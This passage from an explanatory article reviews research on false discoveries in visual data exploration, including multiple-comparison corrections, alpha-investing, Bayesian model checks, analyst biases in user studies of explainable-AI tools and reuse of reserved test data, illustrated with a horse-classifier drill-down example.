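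The right number of comparisons to correct for is hard to determine. The analyst saw 20 averages, but the two choices could have led to any of 100 groups of four. The result is about as extreme as the best of 29 unrelated groups of that size. Even the number of comparisons in one chart is debatable, since a histogram with ten bars contains 45 pairs of bars. *Visual Data Exploration as a Statistical Testing Procedure* (Savvides, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats comparisons within a view and between views as separate sources of error.

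### How often people report noise

To measure how often people fall for such patterns, researchers need data in which they know which patterns are real. Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) generated such data for *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*. Garg and Wang (2022) describe the method in a university lecture, *CS 8803-MDS Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics Lecture 22*. One dataset described people's sleep with ten attributes, such as stress and fitness, and the other described shopping with twelve. Each contained half as many true correlations as attributes, so five of the 45 possible pairs of attributes in the sleep data were correlated.

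The 28 participants were moderately experienced analysts according to Hullman and Gelman (2021), in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, but university students according to the lecture. They dragged attributes onto a canvas, filtered the charts, thought aloud and wrote down any reliable observations. The researchers tracked their eye movements and went through the recordings with them afterwards. The researchers collected an average of 5.5 explicit insights per person, which the participants had written down, and 22.1 implicit ones, which were comparisons they had made but not reported.

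To check an insight, the researchers turned it into a hypothesis:

1. They classified it as a claim about a mean, a variance, the shape of a distribution, a ranking or a correlation.
2. They wrote it in a form that a program could test. One participant noted that people over 55 seemed to sleep less than younger people. This became a comparison of the mean hours of sleep at ages 55 to 75 with the mean at ages 15 to 55.
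3. They determined whether it was true. They had built the correlations into the data themselves. For other claims, they generated 100 million records from the same model and ran the test on those.

Over 60% of the insights were wrong. Pu and Kay quote an average accuracy of 37.5% and an average false discovery rate of 73.8%. The false discovery rate covers only claims that a pattern exists, while accuracy also covers claims that no pattern exists.

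Zgraggen and colleagues then compared three ways of confirming the insights with statistical tests at the 5% level. The tests shuffled the data many times and measured how often chance alone produced an equally large difference.

| Confirmation | False discovery rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Test on the same data | 11% |
| Test on the same data, corrected for all explicit and implicit insights | 6% |
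| Test on new data | 4.6% |

The correction they used, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, aims to limit the false discovery rate. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_k \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

and accepts the first $k$ findings. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, and $\alpha$ is the target rate, here 0.05.) Suppose a participant reports five insights with p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.02, 0.035 and 0.3. With $m = 5$, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four pass. If the participant also made 20 unreported comparisons with p-values above 0.05, $m$ is 25 and the limits start at 0.002, 0.004 and 0.006. Now only the first insight passes. Leaving out the boring comparisons would therefore have made three more findings look reliable.

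The drop from 74% to 11% in the table involves no correction for multiple comparisons, so most of the false insights would have failed an ordinary test on the data the participants were looking at. Their main error was taking small differences seriously without considering sampling error. Repeated searching was a smaller part of the problem. True correlations were also so few that someone who guessed pairs of attributes at random in the sleep data would have been wrong 89% of the time. The 74% might therefore be lower in data with more real patterns.

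According to the lecture, people with more statistical training or more experience with charts did not do significantly better. With 28 participants, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

### Rewards and displays of uncertainty

The participants were neither rewarded for being right nor penalized for being wrong. In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) argue that without such stakes nobody can say whether 60% is too high, since the participants may have thought it worse to miss a pattern than to report a false one. The charts also didn't show uncertainty directly. Sarma and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Battle and Heer in which people answered specific questions, such as which part of an aircraft seemed to suffer the most damage, and got at most 25% wrong. But such questions are about the dataset itself, so people can answer them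 just by reading the chart correctly.

In their own experiment, 180 people recruited online played a business analyst who had to decide which sales regions were profitable on average. Each region had 200 stores, but participants saw the profits of only 20 of them. Every screen showed 12, 16 or 20 regions at once, and each person worked through 30 screens. The simulation gave each region a 70% chance of being unprofitable. Participants earned or lost points for each decision, and good scores earned money:

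| | Region is profitable | Region is not profitable |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as profitable | +50 | −150 |
| Marked as not profitable | −40 | +10 |

Participants lost three times as much for a false discovery as they earned for a true one, to encourage a false discovery rate of no more than 25%. A third of them saw a scatterplot of the 20 stores, a third saw the mean with a 50% confidence interval, and a third saw a curve showing how likely different values of the mean were. For comparison, Sarma and colleagues calculated the results of making every decision by a statistical test, with and without the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

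| Method | False discovery rate | Participants with a positive average score | Participants who did worse than uncorrected tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatterplot | Higher than for uncorrected tests | 0% | 80% |
| Mean and interval | 39% | 23% | 48% |
| Curve | 34% | 32% | 35% |
| Uncorrected tests | 43% to 46% | | |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 5% to 17% | | |

Displaying the uncertainty helped, although neither display brought the rate down to 25%. The scatterplot contains enough information to estimate the uncertainty, but 39 of the 60 people who saw it just counted the dots above and below zero. In the group with the curve, 28 people looked at how much of it lay below zero or some other profit level, which is much closer to a proper test. However, cautious participants also missed more of the profitable regions.

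Sarma and colleagues take the lower rates as a sign that participants partly corrected for multiple comparisons, but the evidence for this is weak. Participants who were cautious from the start would produce the same result, and the rate of false positives did not fall when the screen showed more regions. Only two of the 180 participants described adjusting in advance, one by mentally lengthening each interval by half. Others became more careful after losing points, and nine sometimes guessed at random.

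It's also unclear that participants should have become stricter when they saw more regions. Under this scoring system, marking a region as profitable raises the expected score whenever its probability of being profitable exceeds 64%. The points for each region add up, so this threshold is the same for 12 regions as for 20.

All participants had the same rewards, so the experiment can't show how much the rewards contributed. Participants also answered one fixed question about charts that someone else had chosen, rather than drilling down themselves. Still, the results are a good reason to draw an interval around every average in a drill-down tool. Intervals take little effort to add and show how uncertain the averages of small subsets are.

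### A budget for false discoveries

A tool can also do the correcting. Zhao and colleagues built a system called AWARE that treats charts as tests and keeps count of them while the analyst explores. It uses three default rules:

- A chart of the whole dataset is not a test.
- A chart with a filter tests whether the filter makes any difference compared with the whole dataset.
- Two charts side by side with opposite filters test whether the two groups differ, and this test replaces the earlier one.

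The user can change a hypothesis, or delete it if the chart was only for orientation.

The usual corrections don't suit this situation because they require the total number of tests in advance. Recalculating them after every new chart would be confusing, since a finding could be significant at one moment but not the next, like the insight with a p-value of 0.008 in the example above. A version of Bonferroni for an open-ended list of tests halves the threshold at each test, but by the tenth test the p-value would have to be below 0.00005.

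AWARE therefore uses alpha-investing, a method by Foster and Stine in which each test costs part of a budget and each discovery earns some back. For a target of $\alpha = 0.05$, it works as follows:

1. Start with a budget of $W_0 = 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$.
2. Before each test, set a threshold $\alpha_j$ that the budget can cover.
3. If the p-value is above the threshold, subtract $\alpha_j/(1-\alpha_j)$ from the budget.
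4. If it is at or below the threshold, record a discovery and add 0.05 to the budget.
5. Stop when the budget can't cover another test.

Zhao and colleagues propose several rules for setting the threshold. The simplest keeps it constant, for example at 0.0047, so that each failure costs a tenth of the initial budget. Four tests might then go like this:

| Test | p-value | Discovery | Budget afterwards |
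|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | No | 0.0428 |
| 2 | 0.001 | Yes | 0.0928 |
| 3 | 0.2 | No | 0.0880 |
| 4 | 0.004 | Yes | 0.1380 |

The first result would have counted as significant in an ordinary test. Ten failures at the start would use up the whole budget, and a discovery adds enough to it for about ten more failures. Later tests never change an earlier decision.

Another rule uses a fixed share of whatever is left on each test. If the share is three quarters, the threshold is 0.034 for the first test and, after a failure, 0.009 for the second. This suits an analyst whose first questions are the most important. A third rule, which suits drilling down, lowers the threshold for small subsets. One version multiplies the threshold by the square root of the subset's share of the data. For 25 photographs out of 10,000, this lowers a threshold of 0.0047 to 0.0002.

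The method limits a quantity close to the false discovery rate. If $V$ is the number of false discoveries and $R$ the number of all discoveries, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le 0.05\,\big(\mathbb{E}[R] + 0.95\big)$$

This allows an average of 0.05 false discoveries per session in pure noise, where every discovery is false. If an analyst averages ten discoveries per session, it allows an average of about 0.55 false ones.

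In simulations, all the rules kept the false discovery rate at about 5% or lower. Zhao and colleagues also replayed 115 hypotheses from people who had explored census data. There, the rate stayed well below 5% with the constant threshold and the rule for small subsets, but reached up to 9% with the other rules in the largest samples. This second test favoured cautious rules because the researchers had used the strict Bonferroni correction on the full data to decide which hypotheses were true.

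The guarantee is weaker for a drill-down because Zhao and colleagues assume that the tests are independent, while each subset in a drill-down lies inside the one before. In the example with 400 photographs, the analyst had chosen the first group for its high average, so subsets of that group were more likely to have high averages too. A threshold of 0.0047 therefore does not limit the chance of a false positive in the second selection to 0.47%.

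An analyst can also gain budget too easily. In the horse example, the mean corner attribution rose from 0.26 to 2.6 because the analyst selected photographs with high corner attributions. A test of whether this filter changes the mean is certain to succeed, so AWARE's default rule would record a discovery and add 0.05 to the budget. The discovery is true but trivial, and the analyst could use the added budget on doubtful findings. A tool should not test any variable that was used to select the data.

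Picking out the best discoveries afterwards can also raise the expected share of false ones. Zhao and colleagues prove that this share does not rise if users select a few important findings independently of the p-values. In practice, people tend to choose the most impressive results. The statistician Rianne de Heide warns that biologists who first correct for false discoveries and then keep only the largest effects can severely violate the correction's guarantee.

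Finally, the analyst is supposed to stop exploring when the budget runs out. Zhao and colleagues admit that this is hard to convey, and they leave for future work the question of how to continue exploring after that.

### Whether looking at a chart is a test

Hullman and Gelman reject the premise that each chart corresponds to one test. A person who looks at a scatterplot may notice clumps, a trend or a lopsided shape without having thought of any of these beforehand. A single chart can therefore involve many tests, some of which the analyst couldn't have named. Also, the hypothesis that a filter makes no difference at all is often implausible, so the analyst learns little by rejecting it.

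In their view, people who look at a chart compare it with what they expected to see. Hullman and Gelman describe this as a model check. The analyst has some model of how the data came about, with unknown quantities $\theta$, and imagines new data $y^{\text{rep}}$ that the model could produce. After taking the observed data $y$ into account, the model predicts new data with the distribution

$$p(y^{\text{rep}}\mid y) = \int p(y^{\text{rep}}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta$$

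If the real chart looks unlike the imagined ones, the model is missing something, and how they differ suggests what is missing. People are poor at imagining random data, so Hullman and Gelman want tools to draw it for them. In one of their examples, an analyst at a sleep-tracker company thinks fitness affects sleep differently among men who have used a tracker before. A few datasets simulated from a suitable model show that a difference this small is probably unreliable.

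A drill-down tool could help an analyst judge whether a high average is just noise, without using a complicated model. Suppose a chart shows 50 averages of 25 attributions each, and the highest is 0.45. The tool could shuffle the attributions among the photographs and redraw the chart 20 times. If the attributions are pure noise, many of the shuffled charts will contain an average at least that high, and the analyst will see that 0.45 is not unusual. The analyst compares whole charts, so there is no need to count the comparisons within each one.

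This doesn't remove the problem of looking at many charts. Hullman and Gelman treat an existing method, the lineup, as a special case of model checking. In a lineup, the analyst tries to pick out the real chart from among 19 simulated ones. Someone who does this for 100 charts of pure noise will still succeed about five times by luck.

A Bayesian model can also correct the exaggeration itself. Pu and Kay recommend regularisation, which pulls extreme estimates towards the overall average, for analysts who care more about the size of an effect than about significance. If the true means of the subsets have a standard deviation of $\tau$, and $\bar{y}$ is the average of all the subset averages $y_j$, the adjusted estimate for subset $j$ is

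$$\bar{y} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}^2}\,(y_j-\bar{y})$$

In the earlier example with real differences, $\tau$ and the standard error were both 0.2, so the formula halves the highest average from 0.64 to 0.32, which is the correct value on average. When all the true means are 0, $\tau$ is 0 and the estimate falls from 0.45 to about 0. In practice the tool has to estimate $\tau$ from the spread of the averages of all the bins, including those the analyst ignored. It has already calculated these averages to draw the chart.

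Hullman and Gelman offer a theory and design proposals, but no experiment showing that analysts would make fewer mistakes. They acknowledge that simulated data could overwhelm some users, that people might rely on unsuitable models, and that the whole approach might be wrong. Regularisation also makes rare faults harder to find, because it pulls in the averages of small subsets most strongly, including the few that really are exceptional. An engineer looking for something like the copyright tag should therefore see the original average next to the adjusted one.

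## How analysts misjudge what they find

An analyst can see correct averages, suitable comparisons and valid intervals and still draw the wrong conclusion. Even a perfectly rational analyst would have to allow for sampling error, selection bias, the choice of parent subset and repeated searching. Cognitive biases are errors of judgement that such an analyst would not make. One way to detect these biases is to show two groups of people the same charts in different orders. If the groups reach systematically different conclusions, the cause must lie in their judgement, because the data are identical.

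Sampling error and analyst bias often occur together. A small subset has sampling error no matter who examines it, and an analyst who believes in the "law of small numbers" adds a bias by expecting the subset to closely resemble the full dataset.

### Four biases in a drill-down

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief instead of evidence against it. It can affect an analyst whenever they choose which samples to inspect next. Someone who suspects that the network relies on the copyright tag will select photographs whose heatmaps are bright in the tagged corner, and may never open a tagged photograph whose heatmap is dark there.

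Anchoring means relying too heavily on the first piece of information, even after later information shows it is wrong. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) gives the example of a team that assumes from the start that age and income best predict creditworthiness, and keeps this view although its data later point to recent payment history. In a drill-down, the first piece of information is the aggregated explanation. An analyst who has seen a dim corner in the average heatmap may dismiss a subset of individual heatmaps with bright corners as oddities.

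*Why do explanations fail?* (2024) describes availability bias, the tendency to treat examples that come easily to mind as more typical than they are. It mainly affects the end of a drill-down, when the analyst opens single samples. One photograph with a glaring tag in the corner is easier to remember than a histogram showing that 375 of 400 photographs have nothing unusual there.

Misplaced trust, meaning too much or too little confidence in a network or its explanation, can arise at every step of a drill-down. According to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, people may take an explanation as a sign of competence without examining it, and may overestimate how much they have learned from it. The last step is especially risky because a detailed heatmap of one photograph can look more convincing than an average. Interactive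 features do not solve this problem. Kaur and colleagues (2024) cite several studies in which people misused and over-trusted interpretability tools, even though such tools often let users compare single samples and groups of errors.

Each experiment below covers one part of this process, and none followed people all the way from an average to a single sample.

### Whether the order of examples matters

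Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested for order effects in two online experiments with a total of 713 participants. Participants believed they were correcting an AI model that found faces in blurred photographs, but there was no model. The researchers had placed a box on each photograph to show where the model had supposedly found the face, and participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place.

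In the first experiment, 359 people checked 40 boxes each, of which 24 were correct. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half of the session to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%.

The order in which people saw the model's errors hardly affected how well they did. The average overlap between a participant's box and the true position of the face was 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75 in the three groups. Their ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness were also nearly identical, between 3.06 and 3.13 on a seven-point scale. The groups differed most clearly on difficult photographs where the model's box was wrong. The boxes drawn by people who saw most of the errors early overlapped the model's wrong box by 19% on average, compared with 24% in both other groups. Pesenti and colleagues interpret this as a small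 primacy effect, in which early errors made people more wary of the model.

The difference is more substantial than it looks. Even perfect answers would have scored about 12.5%, because half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face and the other half missed it completely. Early errors cut the agreement above that baseline from about 11.5 points to 6.5. But tiredness could have contributed, since this group saw three quarters of its wrong boxes in the first half of the session, when people were still fresh.

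In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the researchers had updated the model in between. In the first session, the model was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. The second session was the same for everyone. Average agreement with the model in that session was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61, which was not a significant difference, and trust did not differ either. Accuracy on wrong boxes differed by at most 0.02, which may be noise. The researchers had planned for an 82% chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect, so these results are evidence against a large effect but not against a tiny one.

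Participants may have reset their expectations when they heard about the update. An analyst who drills down hears of no update, because the network stays the same, so the first experiment is the better guide to this case.

Neither experiment closely resembles a drill-down. Participants did not choose their examples, saw no averages and could check each box by eye. Pesenti and colleagues contrast their work with a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues, whose participants chose which cases to inspect. Those who first saw correct behaviour relied on the system too much and made more mistakes, while those who first saw errors underestimated it. Order may therefore matter more when people choose their own examples, although the 2021 experiment also differed in other ways, such as not letting participants correct the system.

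### Understanding a model and trusting it

Losing trust in a model is a good outcome if the model does not deserve that trust. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, using six displays from five explanation tools, including SHAP and LIME. In a series of surveys, 818 people, mostly without expertise in machine learning, each looked at seven loan scenarios and answered questions about what the model would decide and why, whether it was biased, and how much they trusted it. The main model was clearly unfair. In a test set, it recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

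Among the 438 people who compared the existing tools, those who understood the model better trusted it slightly less, with a correlation of −0.28. Perceived bias appears to explain this. Each additional point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. The indirect effect of comprehension on trust is the product:

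$$0.27 \times (-2.35) \approx -0.63$$

The remaining direct effect was 0.05, not significantly different from zero. People seem to have trusted the model less because they noticed it was unfair, as they should have.

Participants' impressions of how well they understood the model had a correlation of only 0.33 with their actual scores, so these impressions account for about 11% of the variation in scores. An analyst's confidence in having understood a subset is therefore weak evidence that they have.

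Kaufman and colleagues then ran three experiments that each changed one aspect. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation:

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the size and direction of each feature's effect explicitly | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replace the unfair model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
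| Use a more complex display instead of a simpler one | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the first two experiments, trust changed as it should have. In the third, it rose with a more complex display, although the model was just as unfair as before. This display added charts when the user pointed at a feature, much as a drill-down tool adds detail on request. People who expected the model to give them a loan, or who agreed that it should refuse them one, trusted it far more than others did (d = 1.26). This effect was even larger and had little to do with the display.

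Each display explained a decision about one applicant, so the task resembles only the last step of a drill-down. It shows how people read an explanation but not how they choose which one to look at.

### Conclusions that an explanation cannot support

Researchers do not always agree on what counts as understanding an explanation. In one display from that study, Kaufman and colleagues used curves to show how an applicant's result would change if a single feature changed, and they taught participants to judge a feature's importance by how far its curve swings. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, treat essentially the same inference as a mistake. In their view, such a curve shows what would happen at other values of the feature, not how much the current value contributed to the current score.

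In a first round of interviews, nine people without training in machine learning saw three kinds of explanation for one applicant's credit score. They mostly understood what each explanation showed, but rarely noticed when it could not answer a question. All nine inferred importance from the curves. They also all assumed that the trends for this applicant would hold for others, which is the mistake to avoid at the end of a drill-down.

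Showing the three explanations side by side did not reliably help. Participants tended to rely on the one they found most intuitive and use the others to confirm it. One participant inferred the most important features from the curves, saw that the attributions seemed to agree, and concluded that the curves were a valid measure of importance. The linked charts in a drill-down tool could easily encourage the same reasoning.

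Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that handles each question in four steps:

1. Identify what the user wants to know.
2. Check whether the explanation on the screen can answer it.
3. If it cannot, tell the user why.
4. Show another explanation that can.

They tested it online with 316 people, who saw either attributions or curves for two applicants. One group had only the explanation, another could also question a chatbot that stopped after the third step, and the last used the full version. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of these questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants recognised this:

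| | Explanation only | Chatbot without step 4 | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

These are large improvements. Accuracy also rose on the answerable questions, from 68% to 80% for attributions, so participants had not just learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. The chatbot could have taught them to do that, since 77.5% of their questions to it went beyond the explanation on the screen. Participants took the test straight after the practice, so the results don't show how long the benefit lasts.

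Xuan and colleagues studied only explanations of single applicants, but the four steps would suit a drill-down tool. If an analyst viewing one heatmap asks whether the network usually relies on the tag, the tool could explain that one photograph cannot show how common this is, and then open the histogram.

The task in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) is closer to a drill-down. Participants looked at groups of images that an algorithm had selected as likely weak spots of a model and tried to work out what the model was getting wrong. Different people formed different hypotheses from the same group. Even when a description fitted most of the images in a group, the model did not necessarily do badly on images of that description in general. Similarly, in the horse example, all 25 photographs with bright corners may have tags, but the network may still ignore the tag in many other photographs.

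### Stating an expectation before seeing the data

Analysts may judge a chart better if they first commit to a prediction. In *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people 16 questions, such as how a programmer's income relates to free time. Half first tilted a line to show the relationship they expected and set how uncertain they were. The others made no prediction. Everyone then saw a scatterplot of 9 or 40 points and described the relationship they thought was true. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew the true relationships, and they had made six of the scatterplots misleading.

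Participants who stated their expectations first were right 54% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the others. Of the relationships they reported, 47.2% were false, compared with 53.5% for the others. The paper gives these differences in relative terms, as 21% more correct inferences and 12% fewer false discoveries. The absolute differences are 9.5 and 6.3 percentage points. Stating expectations first is useful and took hardly any time, although almost half of the relationships these participants reported were still false.

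Koonchanok and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. People may become more sceptical of implausible data when they recall what they already know. Making a prediction may also lead them to think harder about the data, just as students learn more when they explain a topic to themselves.

The results fit the second mechanism better. If scepticism were the main cause, the benefit should have been largest with misleading scatterplots, but it was about the same with accurate ones. The group that stated expectations was also significantly less trusting of the large samples, which were the most reliable. One participant rejected a large sample because it did not match their stated belief, which looks like anchoring. But each person saw only two large samples, so the evidence for this side effect is weak.

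The design also favoured people who relied on their expectations, because the researchers had set the true relationships to match what 40 other people expected on average. The slopes in misleading samples of nine points were off by about 0.27. Someone who gave equal weight to the data and a correct expectation would halve this error to about 0.14. But suppose the true slope is 0.5 and the sample shows it accurately. Someone who expects no relationship and weights the two equally would estimate a slope of 0.25, which is an error of 0.25. An engineer looking for unknown faults is often in the second situation, since few people would expect a copyright tag to matter.

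In a second experiment, 120 people all stated their expectations first. For some, the tool highlighted the points that contradicted those expectations, and for others it shaded the range where new points should fall. Neither the highlighting nor the shading significantly improved accuracy.

Before each click in a drill-down, the analyst could write down a prediction, for example that the photographs in the clump will all show riders. The record makes a failed prediction harder to overlook, but it protects less against a false explanation that looks right. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants recorded their own choice before seeing an AI's suggestion, and how closely they looked at the explanation depended on how surprising it was. An analyst may likewise skim a heatmap that looks as expected.

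A tool can also show analysts which data they have already examined. *Left, Right, and Gender* (2021) tested this on data about politicians and films. People who saw traces of their own activity explored more actively, but the researchers suspect the traces may have strengthened conscious biases. A trace can show that an analyst has opened only photographs with bright corners, but the analyst may have done so on purpose.

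### Whether interaction protects against these errors

Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021) argue in *Explainability Requires Interactivity* that static heatmaps encourage confirmation bias, because people easily find the pattern they expect in them. They examined a network that recognises smiles, which seemed to work as intended because its heatmaps were bright around the mouth.

They then edited the faces with an image generator and watched the network's score change. On one face, darker skin and hair turned an uncertain prediction into a confident "not smiling". Make-up turned it into a confident "smiling", although the expression hardly changed. The heatmaps had not revealed this, because they show where the network responds but not which colour it responds to.

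The study by Kirchler and colleagues gives good evidence that a heatmap can hide an important fault, but much weaker evidence that interaction leads people to better conclusions. It covered a small number of faces and did not test whether other users would find the faults. Some edits changed more than intended; for example, the face with darker skin also had slightly larger eyes. On another face, make-up had the opposite effect. The researchers acknowledge that confirmation bias may persist in an interactive tool.

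The argument only partly applies to selecting subsets. As with the copyright tags earlier, a clean edit directly tests whether a feature affects the score, but selected groups of photographs may also differ in other ways. Suppose an analyst selects faces with make-up and finds that they have higher smile scores. Kirchler and colleagues suspect that in the training photographs, which show celebrities, women at public events were more likely to both wear make-up and smile. Faces with make-up could score higher even if the network ignored make-up. Average heatmaps for the two groups would not show whether the network uses make-up, because both could be bright around the mouth.

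Users can test only the edits they think of trying, but a map like ViRelAy's can help them notice photographs that nobody had a theory about.

Other studies of interactive explanations also had mixed results. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), interaction gave 24 participants more control and quicker access to relevant information, but some controls were overwhelming. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024) let people direct an image classifier's attention and then accept or reject its original answer. Their decisions were not always more accurate than with fixed explanations.

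### Language models as explorers

If a language model makes the selections instead of a person, its biases matter. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) measured one of these biases with a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, which they had to discover by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" and proposes 8, 10, 12 gets a yes but learns little. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would also get a yes, which would refute the guess.

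Only six people got the rule right on their first attempt. On average, they had proposed 1.79 sets that contradicted their current guess for every set that fitted it. The ratio for the others was 0.24.

Jhaveri and colleagues gave similar puzzles to eleven language models, counting versions with and without written reasoning separately. Each model played 80 games and could propose up to 45 sets of numbers per game. Without special instructions, every model proposed more sets that fitted its guess than sets that contradicted it. The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and those with a higher ratio of contradicting sets tended to do better. This ratio doesn't fully explain their success, because the three Qwen3 models solved more puzzles when they reasoned before answering, even though their ratios fell.

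The researchers then tried two instructions from earlier work with people. "Think in opposites" tells the model to pick a property of the last set and propose a set with the opposite property. "Dual goal" asks it to find two rules at once, one for the sets that fit and one for all the others. Averaging the paper's results for each type of model gives these success rates:

| | No extra instruction | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
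|---|---|---|---|
| Six models that reason before answering | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models that answer directly | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's headline improvement, from 42% to 56%, therefore applies only to the models that reason first. Training could make part of the benefit permanent. After the smallest Qwen3 model trained on answers it gave under "think in opposites", it also got better at correcting its own math mistakes. On one set of competition problems, it solved 60% within six attempts, up from 33%. The tested models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the strongest available, so current success rates are probably higher.

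Looking for cases that fit a guess is not always a mistake. Jhaveri and colleagues note that, in later work, Klayman and Ha pointed out that such cases can refute a guess that is too broad. Suppose an explorer guesses that the horse network relies on any copyright tag. If it relies only on one agency's tag, the explorer can discover this by opening more tagged photographs. If it relies on any writing in the corner, the explorer can discover this only by looking at photographs without tags.

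Analysts don't know in advance which kind of error a guess contains, so they need to test it both on samples that meet its condition and on samples that don't. A drill-down makes the first test easy, because each selection keeps the samples that meet a condition and hides the rest. Telling analysts to think in opposites would lead them to also check photographs with a bright corner but no tag, and photographs with a tag but a dark corner.

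Every answer in the number puzzles is a correct yes or no, but the evidence in a drill-down can mislead. The average of a small subset is noisy, so it may appear to refute a true guess.

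## Checking a finding after the search

A drill-down ends with an observation, for example that 25 high-scoring horse photographs have bright corners and copyright tags. The analyst found these photographs by searching for something unusual, so they can't also show whether the pattern holds for other photographs. Five checks can turn the observation into a tested claim:

| Check | Error it detects | Error it misses |
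|---|---|---|
| Write the selection as an explicit rule | Criteria that shift to fit the result | A precise rule for the wrong thing |
| Apply the rule to reserved data | Patterns produced by noise or by searching | Faults present in both parts of the data |
| Count all samples that fit the pattern | Conclusions from a few striking cases | Another feature that accompanies the suspected one |
| Compare with random subsets of the same size | Results that are extreme only because the subset is small | Exaggeration from searching, unless the comparison repeats the search |
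| Change the suspected feature | Features that accompany high outputs without affecting them | Backup features and side effects of the edit |

### From a selection to a rule

The rule has to be precise enough for a program to apply it to new photographs. The analyst should specify the attribution method, any reference set, and fixed limits, for instance a horse score of at least 8 and a total attribution above 2 in the bottom left 40 by 40 pixels. "The top 4% of scores" is not precise enough, because the cut-off depends on the dataset and even a collection without horses has a top 4%.

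The claim must be about something other than the corner attribution, because the rule already uses that to select the photographs. "At least 80% of these photographs have a copyright tag" meets this requirement, and whoever looks for the tags should not see the heatmaps beforehand or while checking.

### Testing the rule on reserved data

Before the exploration starts, a program sets aside a random part of the data, which the analyst does not look at until the rule is final. *Significance of Patterns in Data Visualisations* (Savvides, Henelius and colleagues, 2019) describes this approach for data that can be split into two independent parts. Time series and networks often can't be split this way, so the analyst must decide what to test before looking at the data.

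The earlier drill-down through pure noise ended with four photographs. About half of such searches pass an ordinary test. If the analyst instead applies the same two conditions to 400 reserved photographs, the expected average is 0 however long the search was, and only 5% of the results pass.

A failed test is weaker evidence against a finding when the subset is small. If the true average were 0.5, four reserved photographs would give a significant result only 17% of the time. Rare patterns may barely appear in the reserved part. If a dataset contains 25 tagged photographs and the program reserves a fifth of the data, there is a 10% chance that it reserves two or fewer of them.

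Reserved data from the same source can contain the same fault. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to all the "happy" recordings in a set of emotional speech, trained a model on four recording sessions and tested it on a fifth. The AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943. The model seemed better at recognising happiness because the test session contained the coughs too. Only testing on recordings from elsewhere, or with the coughs removed, would expose the fault.

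### Why reserved data lose their value

Reserved data protect against chance findings from a search only as long as they do not influence the search. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that an analyst who repeatedly checks results against the reserved data and adjusts the analysis in response can easily overfit to them, fitting their accidental features.

Even a little information from the reserved data can make a check on that data misleading. Suppose an analyst has 400 reserved photographs and 101 rules that guess at random whether a photograph shows a rider. The analyst checks only whether each rule is right more than half the time on these photographs, and reverses it if not. The rules are then right for about 52% of the reserved photographs, by chance. If all 101 rules vote, the majority is right for about 66% of the same photographs. This is more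 than six standard errors above chance, but on new photographs the vote would be right half the time.

The same thing happens in practice. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites Kaggle's data analysis competitions, where entrants could test their models repeatedly on one dataset before a final test on another. Comparing the two scores frequently revealed significant overfitting to the first dataset.

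One remedy is to let a program answer questions about the reserved data and limit what it reveals. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) compares two such programs. The Reusable Holdout adds random noise to a result on the reserved data before releasing it if that result differs greatly from the one on the explored data. The number of bad hypotheses it can handle grows with the square of the number of reserved samples. The Generic Holdout returns only yes or no, which reveals less than a number, although the voting example shows that many such answers together can still reveal a lot. Without such a program, the analyst should test each claim once, and use fresh data if the result leads to a new claim.

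### Counting all the cases

The drill-down hides every photograph outside the selected range, so the next step is to count the pattern in the full data. The count should come after the reserved-data test, because it uses up the reserved part. In the horse example, it might give these invented figures:

| | Bright corner | Dark corner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| No tag | 10 | 9,910 | 9,920 |
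| Total | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

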